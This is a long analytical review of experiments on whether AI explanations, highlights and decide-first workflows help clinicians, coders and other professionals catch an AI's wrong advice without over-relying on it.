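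Nine of the twelve clinicians who preferred LIME expected it to save considerable or significant time, compared with ten of the fifteen who preferred written rationales. One participant said that highlighting "saves time and we need that", but that written reasons would be better if there were more time. Hou and Wang did not measure how long anyone took to read a note.

A written explanation can state something that no word in the text expresses, such as the stereotype behind a joke. An experiment with lay participants suggests that such explanations can improve decisions but take time. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, while the median time per post rose from 10.6 to about 15 seconds. Naming only the targeted group added almost as much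 time, so most of the increase probably came from thinking about the post rather than reading the explanation.

### Evidence passages for clinical coders

Clinical coders translate patient records into standard disease codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. These records can be very long, so highlights could save coders more time than they save a moderator reading a short post.

*MKE-Coder* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that recommends codes for Chinese medical records and shows the passages that support each one. Two novice coders and two with two to five years of experience coded 100 records three times, with a three-week break between rounds. They used this tool in one round, a tool that recommended codes without evidence in another, and no tool in the third. Two senior coders supplied the correct answers.

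| Improvement with codes and evidence | Novices | More experienced coders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, compared with no tool | 8.65% | 3.35% |
| Accuracy, compared with codes only | 6.66% | 3.30% |
| Speed, compared with no tool | 34% | 37% |
| Speed, compared with codes only | 26% | 33% |

The evidence passages may not have caused these gains, because the codes-only tool also used a different model. That model was less accurate on most measures, and coders lose time when they have to correct a wrong recommendation. A fair test would compare the same recommended codes with and without the evidence. Four coders are also too few to establish how much a typical coder would gain.

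Suggested codes can save a lot of time by themselves. In a trial by Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2024), *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, 15 Norwegian and Swedish coders used a tool that suggested five to seven codes for a piece of text. The tool reduced median coding time by about 46%, or 123 seconds, on longer notes but saved no time on shorter ones. Accuracy did not improve significantly on either.

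In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) report an experiment at a Taiwanese hospital in which eight coders were given a list of recommended codes. The list raised their median F1 score from 0.83 to 0.92 but did not make them faster. The system could also highlight keywords, but only in a section for training new coders, which the experiment did not test.

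You et al. want coders to read less, and say that a coder can skip the rest of the record when the evidence fully supports a code. The more experienced coders judged that nearly half of the evidence sets gave full support, nearly half gave partial support and 3.84% gave none. But good evidence for a recommended code doesn't show that the list of codes is complete. The tool starts from the diagnoses listed in the record, so if doctors treated a condition without listing it, the coder would see neither a code nor a passage for it. The study reports overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether coders who read less missed more of these conditions.

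### Lawyers and fact-checkers

In litigation, lawyers search large document collections for "responsive" documents, which contain information the other side has requested. *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) argues that if software could locate the responsive passages, lawyers could review those instead of whole documents, which would make review faster and cheaper. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) predicts that review would improve in quality as well as speed. Neither claim is a measurement of how lawyers actually work.

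In legal document review, reading only the highlighted passages is safer for deciding that a document is responsive than for deciding that it is not. As *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review* (2023) explains, a document is responsive if any portion of it is. A lawyer can stop looking once she finds one responsive passage, but to decide that a document is not responsive, she has to rule out every passage, including those the software did not mark. Even in a responsive document, if she stops at the highlighted text, she might overlook confidential legal advice a few pages later.

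There seem to be no measurements of how lawyers or professional fact-checkers read with and without highlights. Evidence from moderators and coders is a poor substitute. A moderator usually has the whole post on the screen, while a fact-checker may need a source that the tool did not retrieve.

### Links from a summary to the patient's notes

Highlights can also help a doctor check a summary written by a language model. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a display in which every sentence of the summary is a link. When the doctor clicks one, the display opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the most similar sentence in the note and highlights it.

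The participants were 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians from a range of specialties. Each used the display for about half an hour on a video call, with two invented patient records. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 22 said they were very likely to recommend it. They commented that direct links made the summary easier to trust and saved them from searching through long notes.

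The study had no comparison display and did not measure how quickly or accurately clinicians checked the summaries, or whether they noticed unsupported statements. It therefore shows that clinicians liked the links, but not that the links saved time or made their trust more appropriate. All three researchers disclose that they own shares in the company that makes the software.

The links could create unjustified confidence because the software measures how similar the linked text is to the summary, not whether it supports it. The software labels a match as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70. For example, a summary might state that a patient takes a blood thinner and link to a similar sentence saying that he has stopped taking it. A doctor could notice the contradiction by clicking on the link, but would miss it if they relied on the label alone.

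Participants also liked being able to check only the statements that mattered to them. This saves effort, but a plausible error goes unchecked if it doesn't attract the doctor's attention. Links from the summary to the notes also cannot reveal omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no sentence to click on.

Making information easier to find may not shorten the review. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 cases with AI-drafted reports and charts next to the text. They found it easier to locate information but did not report significant time savings, because they remained responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything.

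### A test of marked and unmarked omissions

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the two accounts. The tool it describes marks sentences in a medical summary that the source doesn't seem to support. It also marks sentences in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary, omissions that ordinary links cannot reveal.

Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of hospital stays or doctor-patient conversations. The researchers randomly chose which summaries would have flags. In every review, the clinicians highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. GPT-5, a language model, had determined which sentences were true omissions.

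| | No flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| True omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| True omissions flagged by the tool | – | 56.7% |
| True omissions highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The study's main result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0% in the share of omissions covered, but an omission counts as covered if the tool flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves is more informative. It rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

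The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians found flagged and unflagged omissions. The tool flagged 56.7% of all true omissions and left 43.3% unflagged. Clinicians highlighted flagged omissions amounting to 38.0% of the total, so they found about two-thirds of those the tool had flagged. They also highlighted unflagged omissions amounting to 22.3% of the total, which is about half of those the tool had left unflagged (22.3 ÷ 43.3). This is close to the 50.4% of omissions they found when they had no flags at all.

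This pattern supports the first account. Flags seem to have helped clinicians notice marked omissions without making them miss more of the unmarked ones, but the Dutch translators who saw uncertainty highlights edited unmarked text less often than those who saw no highlights. The clinicians had explicit instructions to look for missing content, which may have kept them reading.

The estimate is too uncertain to rule out narrowing, though. Given the margin of error on the 22.3%, the clinicians may have found from about 35% to 70% of the unflagged omissions. Those omissions may also have been easier or harder to spot than the flagged ones. All three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, so they knew the tool's purpose and had reason to take the task seriously.

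Noticing more omissions did not clearly lead to better summaries. In GPT-5's assessment of 70 of the edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The flags on unsupported statements had no clear effect either. Clinicians removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences that the tool flagged and 58% of those it missed.

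False flags may be part of the problem. The tool flagged about 25 source sentences per review, and fewer than one in five of those flags marked a true omission. But the clinicians' own highlights were no more precise by GPT-5's standard, so some flags counted as false may reflect disagreement about what belongs in a summary.

A tool that marks enough text to catch most omissions may leave the reader with little to skip. Bedi and colleagues set a later version of their tool to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. To meet that limit, it marked 29% of the sentences in conversations between doctors and patients, but 62% in hospital records and 66% in a set of even longer records.

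## Whether explanations help professionals reject wrong advice

Flags showed the clinicians checking summaries where to look. A doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis from a tool usually gets no such warning and has to notice the mistake herself. Designers often hope that an explanation will reveal the mistake.

A 2023 experiment reviewed by Sánchez suggests how much could be gained by helping professionals reject wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

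| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

These figures come from a simulated session and do not carry over to a screening clinic. They compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, so part of the gap is the help that right suggestions gave. The run of ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool just before it began to make mistakes. A rating one step away from the correct one counted as an error, although some neighbouring ratings lead to similar care.

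Radiologists' overall accuracy also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the inexperienced radiologists' two percentages stayed the same at any error rate, this group would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 77% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. They would be no better at rejecting the second tool's wrong suggestions.

### What an explanation must do to expose an error

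An explanation can expose an error only if it looks different when the model is wrong and the user can see the difference. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor follows it unless its explanation looks wrong to her, in which case she decides for herself and is right 60% of the time.

| When the explanation looks wrong to her | Tool wrong (20 cases) | Tool right (80 cases) | Her correct answers |
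|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly when the tool is wrong | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| Equally often either way | 4 | 16 | 76 |

If she ignored the explanations and always followed the tool, she would be right in 80 cases. The explanations therefore make her more accurate in the first row and less accurate in the second. The second row could occur because the explanations are equally convincing whether or not the tool is right, or because they differ in ways she lacks the knowledge or time to recognise.

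### Heatmaps and written reasons for chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heatmaps could protect clinicians from a systematically biased model, one that makes the same kind of mistake on the same kind of patient. Like the group's later trial of withheld predictions, it used written cases of acute respiratory failure. Clinicians judged nine patients, including two without the AI to set a baseline and six with its predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

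Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they used an ordinary model with heatmaps, and fell 11.3 points below it when they used a biased model without them. Adding heatmaps to the biased predictions recovered 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but this difference could be due to chance. The 4.4-point gain doesn't show whether the heatmaps helped, because it compares clinicians who had both the model and the heatmaps with clinicians who had neither.

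A heatmap shows only which parts of an image the model used. A clinician can see that something is wrong if the model predicts pneumonia and the heatmap highlights a shoulder. But when the model uses the correct part of the lung and still makes the wrong prediction, the heatmap looks the same as it would for a correct one.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing the two conditions, because it varied the quality of the explanations as well as the advice. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, the tool suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was present. A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a heatmap, a quarter with a written reason and a quarter with both. The suggestions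 were right 70% of the time.

Three radiologists scored how much of each explanation was medically correct. The researchers then divided the explanations into a better half and a worse half, which gives four combinations:

| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |

An explanation can mislead even when most of it is true. In one case, the tool wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanation highly, and participants who saw the explanation were more inclined to agree with the tool.

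Explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right advice, but participants' ability to use this difference depended on the format of the explanation. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only a written reason were right 6.2 percentage points less often than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than those who saw both. Misleading written reasons raised agreement with the wrong advice by 10.1 points compared with no explanation.

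When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, however, participants did 6.6 points better with a written reason than with a heatmap. Both results would make sense if people accept poor written reasons more readily than poor heatmaps. Across all cases, the gains and losses cancelled out, and no format was significantly better than showing no explanation.

The combination of heatmap and written reason did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues report its advantage over no explanation as 6.3 points in one passage and, apparently, 4.3 in another. The heatmap may help by letting doctors check a written claim against a place in the image. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right lung, the doctor can investigate the contradiction.

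However, the researchers chose X-rays whose explanations varied widely in quality, so a real tool might produce misleading explanations at a different rate. Several of the differences were barely significant even before adjusting for the number of comparisons.

Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to the safest format. On average, they ranked written reasons highest and heatmaps lowest. They also estimated that the tool with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although both were designed to be equally accurate. The explanations did not save time either. Participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds on one with both a heatmap and written reasons.

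### Whether doctors look at the explanation

Doctors can't use an explanation to spot an error if they don't look at the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. The doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a dose recommended by an invented AI on a screen and could change their prescription. Some recommendations were unsafe.

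The screen always showed four explanations beside the recommendation, mostly as figures and charts: similar cases from the training data, the estimated advantage of the recommended dose, predicted mortality, and the importance of each measurement. The last is closest to a highlighted explanation because it also ranks the inputs by how much they mattered.

The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which Nagendran and colleagues do not regard as an appreciable difference. They conclude that the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation itself and that the explanations did not appear to help the doctors reject unsafe advice.

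The second conclusion is stronger than data from 19 doctors can support. Attention to the explanations rose by 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect such a difference. A doctor might also understand a warning at a glance, so counting fixations doesn't measure what she learned.

The doctors seem to have rejected much of the unsafe advice on vasopressors. Their final doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. Bad recommendations were easy to detect because the doctors had just chosen a dose themselves and could see that the AI's was far from it. For fluid, though, their final doses were about as far from the safe recommendations as from the unsafe ones.

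The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated an explanation more highly did not look at it more. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that doctors will look at an explanation when the advice is dangerous.

### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

The format in which a language model presents its reasons may affect how well a doctor can check them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

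A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a short comment on each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis (chain of thought). The researchers left all the model's mistakes in place.

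Where the table gives a range, the rate depended on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. For the lists, following the advice means giving the first diagnosis listed.

| | One diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Model's first answer right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
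| Followed right diagnoses | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute that gain to the radiologists becoming better at judging whether the model was correct.

The rates for wrong diagnoses do not support this explanation. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons. Those who saw little or no explanation followed about 28%, combining their two rates. Step-by-step reasons therefore did not make radiologists any better at rejecting wrong advice than a bare diagnosis did. They seem to have helped instead by making the model right slightly more often and by making radiologists more likely to accept its correct diagnoses.

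Radiologists in the step-by-step group were also no less likely to follow a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it contained errors. They followed it 94.0% of the time in those cases, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. If they had been checking each step, one would expect them to follow the advice less often when the reasoning was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues note that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

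Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not always reach the right one. Those in the step-by-step group rejected an average of about 2.8 of the model's four wrong diagnoses, but they averaged fewer correct answers than the model alone, which got 16 of 20 right. At least 14.5 of their correct answers came from following correct advice, so fewer than 1.5 of the 2.8 rejections can have led to a correct diagnosis. In at least 47% of rejections, then, they replaced the model's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

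Radiologists often followed wrong diagnoses from the lists. This is more striking, because doctors often draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list look complete, and that doctors then stop looking beyond it.

One of the cases shows how that could happen. A 59-year-old woman had been blind in one eye for several years when the eye became painful. Scans showed a mass behind it and tumours elsewhere in her body. The step-by-step answer connected the long blindness to a cancer that had begun in the eye, and correctly concluded that it was a melanoma that had spread. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma", followed by two other cancers and two inflammatory diseases. It did not include melanoma, and none of the comments mentioned how long she had been blind.

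But the comparison between the formats is somewhat unfair to the lists, whose first answer was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step answers. Radiologists might also have got the extra cases wrong without advice. Nobody recorded their diagnoses before showing them the advice, so a match with the model's mistake does not prove that the model caused the radiologist's error. In three of the seven cases, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, where a careful reader could have found it.

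Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for these differences. Step-by-step reasons remained the best format when they accounted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. In another analysis, they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, and the advantage of step-by-step reasons over lists shrank from 9.7 points to 3.9 and was no longer significant.

A third analysis kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The published percentages are consistent with eight of the 20 cases being kept. Accuracy was 78% without AI, 90% with one diagnosis, 96% with a list and 94% with step-by-step reasons. With scores this high, the model must have been right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about responses to wrong advice. They do suggest that lists do no harm when the first answer is correct.

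A hospital could therefore take the trial as a warning about lists from a model that is often wrong, but the trial is weaker evidence that step-by-step reasons help radiologists catch errors.

### Physicians and laypeople judging skin diseases

The second condition, that the user can judge the explanation, suggests that experts should benefit more than novices. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint of work that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The two groups, 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians, did different tasks with photographs of skin. Each person saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, either alone or with one kind of explanation: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model.

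The laypeople decided whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how its advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

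Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written reasons had the largest effect. They also produced the largest gain in overall accuracy, 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. On these figures, written reasons would make laypeople more accurate overall than the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Higher overall accuracy doesn't show that people are better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and written reasons evidently did not help them do so.

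This may be because the language model received a prediction and then generated reasons for it. When the AI wrongly called a harmless but unusual mole a melanoma, the text described the mole's two halves as mismatched. The description was roughly accurate, and asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. A system that generates reasons for whatever prediction it receives will often produce text that sounds just as good when the prediction is wrong, so the first condition fails regardless of the user's expertise.

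The physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin diseases, without patient histories, and typed up to three diagnoses. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Its wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with the predictions. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the AI's errors.

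That conclusion may mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. Wrong advice can lower accuracy only where the physician would otherwise have been right. Each physician received about 2.5 wrong predictions. If physicians were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 correct answers to wrong ones across all 153 physicians, or 11 for each type of display. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's.

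The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Medical students were more often deferential than physicians, and deferential physicians had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. These findings are weak evidence that expertise protects people from bad advice, because the measure doesn't separate participants who followed the AI from those who didn't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would still have about a three-in-four chance of being called deferential.

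The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, therefore reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. But the difference could easily be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that explanations did not measurably improve the physicians' accuracy beyond the prediction alone.

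Written reasons may also have helped physicians judge how likely they were to be right. Physicians who saw them were more confident when they were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. The relationship held even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a specialist, which may be more useful than a slightly better guess from a photograph. The experiment didn't let physicians consult one, so it couldn't measure this benefit.

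Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its advice before forming their own view, particularly if the advice came with written reasons. This is relevant to how hospitals introduce these tools.

### Explanations that raise trust instead of scrutiny

Several of these results would make sense if explanations increased trust in a tool without improving users' judgement of its advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its predictions with text and marked regions of the image.

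Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined how trust might lead to over-reliance. They recruited 200 people, none of them professionals, through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete online studies. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The underlying model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered its inputs until half of its answers were wrong.

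For 102 of the participants, the screen also showed how much features of the car had contributed to the answer, as calculated with SHAP. The rest saw only the answer. All participants then completed a questionnaire on how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they considered it for the result.

In Matschak and colleagues' study, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned their correct answers more often overall (+0.173 in standardised units). This net association combines two opposing effects. Transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes (−0.255), but it was also associated with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible, which in turn were together associated with more mistakes (+0.428).

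The experiment does not establish this account of how an explanation might backfire, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the feeling of transparency. Someone inclined to trust computers may report that the AI is transparent, competent and responsible, and may also follow its wrong advice, without any of these causing the others. Participants answered the questionnaire after the task, so following the AI may also have shaped their answers.

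The explanations had a much smaller effect, raising perceived transparency by only 0.192. Multiplying this by the net association of 0.173 gives an effect of about 0.03 on the number of correct answers people abandoned. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. The study is therefore a reason to measure trust and responsibility in professionals, who can lose a licence over a bad decision, but it is not evidence that feature explanations make them less careful.

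### How far this applies to highlighted text

None of these trials tested highlighted words in a written record. Like highlights, heatmaps mark parts of the input, but colour over a lung doesn't tell a doctor what the model found there. Highlights may be easier to judge because words such as "calf swelling" name a finding that she can check in the patient.

Written reasons, unlike highlights, connect the evidence to a conclusion. This makes them persuasive, and a language model can write them for almost any prediction. Highlights contain only words from the record. Because they contain no argument, the over-reliance that Kayser and colleagues found with written reasons may be weaker with highlights alone. The step-by-step reasons in the radiology trial fall in between, because they mostly repeated findings from the case description and said what each one suggested. A radiologist could check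 them all in seconds because the text was only 55 words long, but in a long hospital record she would need links to the passages.

The closest evidence on professionals who work with text comes from the study of content moderators. Labelled highlights did not measurably mislead the moderators, but did not help them catch the tool's mistakes either.

The cause of an error also affects whether a highlight can expose it. Suppose the emergency doctor's tool predicts a blood clot in four patients who don't have one.

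| Why the prediction is wrong | Highlighted words | What the doctor needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned an irrelevant pattern | "transferred by" | To see that the words have nothing to do with clots |
| The model missed a negation | "calf swelling", from "no calf swelling" | To read the whole phrase |
| The record lacks an important finding | "calf swelling", "long flight" | To have heard the wheeze herself |
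| The model gave genuine evidence too much weight | "calf swelling", "long flight" | To estimate the risk of a clot herself |

For the first two patients, a doctor with a few seconds to spare could notice that the highlights look wrong. Even in these cases, the highlights must accurately show what the model relied on.

For the other two patients, the highlights look exactly as they would if the patient had a clot. The doctor can reject the prediction only by using information the highlights don't contain, such as the wheeze or her own estimate of the risk. If the highlighted words match what she would expect for a clot, they may make her less likely to go back and listen to the patient's chest.

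## Workflow and training changes meant to produce appropriate reliance

The emergency doctor is more likely to give the wheeze proper weight if she has to name a diagnosis before the tool shows her one. Changes like this alter when she sees the advice, how much thought she must give it, what she knows about such tools, or whether she later learns which diagnosis was correct. The score and the highlights stay the same.

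### Deciding before seeing the advice

People tend to adjust too little from the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who sees "clot, 72%" on opening the record starts from the tool's answer. If she commits to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's answer, she starts from her own examination, but she may then anchor on her own diagnosis instead.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists saw an AI's output. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and added a red flag to those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own answers, which they could then change. The majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists served as the correct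 answer.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

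Radiologists who made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice followed it less, whether it was right or wrong. According to the figures in the third and fourth rows, showing the advice from the start gives higher accuracy unless the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. With only 19 participants, the four-point gap on wrong advice could easily be due to chance.

The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer rarely changed their minds. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The published accuracy and agreement rates imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, so keeping their answers was usually under-reliance.

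The order also mattered least for the most serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, the two groups marked it as present at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%.

Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists, but they felt it did. They rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis is tiresome, like returning to a task after an interruption.

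*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a larger trial, with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a language model each assessed the case, and the model then wrote a synthesis comparing their views. Clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it came second and 75% with traditional resources, so both orders helped, with little difference between them.

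The model, however, anchored on the clinicians' diagnoses. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, a later check of 58 cases compared the model's output with each clinician's three initial diagnoses. All three matched in 48% of cases when the model answered second and in 3% when it answered first, despite instructions to reason independently. A doctor could mistake this agreement for confirmation. To get an independent second opinion, a hospital would have to withhold the doctor's diagnoses from the model until it has given its own.

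### How less over-reliance can leave accuracy flat

The earlier example of a doctor with 100 cases shows why changing the order of steps can alter behaviour without altering results. The number she got right was 65, plus 20 times her relative AI reliance, plus 10 times her relative self-reliance. Suppose the clinic now makes her decide first.

| Effect on the doctor | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct answers |
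|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.40 | 81 |
| Follows all advice less often | 0.40 | 0.60 | 79 |
| Follows less advice, especially wrong advice | 0.40 | 0.80 | 81 |
| Rejects more wrong advice only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 85 |

In the third row, she abandons two correct answers instead of six, but she also misses four more of the tool's helpful corrections. A study that reported only over-reliance would show an improvement, and one that reported only accuracy would show no effect. She has become better at telling good advice from bad, since she now follows 40% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, compared with 60% of each before. But she has also become more reluctant to follow any advice, which cancels the gain in accuracy.

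When the two disagree, the tool is right twice as often as the doctor, so a fall in relative AI reliance loses twice as many correct decisions as an equal rise in relative self-reliance gains. The better the tool, the better a cautious user must be at telling its good advice from its bad to make more correct decisions overall. A clinic might still prefer the third row if the errors the doctor now avoids are more dangerous than the ones she adds, but it would need to count the two kinds separately.

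### Forcing the user to think

Designers can also make advice harder to accept without thought, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, which used lay participants recruited online, 199 of whom remained in the analysis. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

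Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: clicking to see the advice, answering first and then revising, or waiting 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove. The third row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
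|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But they seem to have lost almost as many correct answers on the far more numerous questions where the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely moved. Participants without any AI correctly answered 49% of the questions the AI got wrong, so even with the forcing designs, people did much worse on those questions than they would have without the advice.

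Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse when the AI's advice was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted more, so satisfaction is a bad way to choose between designs. A doctor with 60 predictions a day would also lose half an hour to the wait.

Withholding part of the explanation is a gentler way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. It reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

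Having people answer before they see an AI's suggestion does not guarantee that they will read its explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 lay participants predicted which students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer, which was right in 11 of 15 cases.

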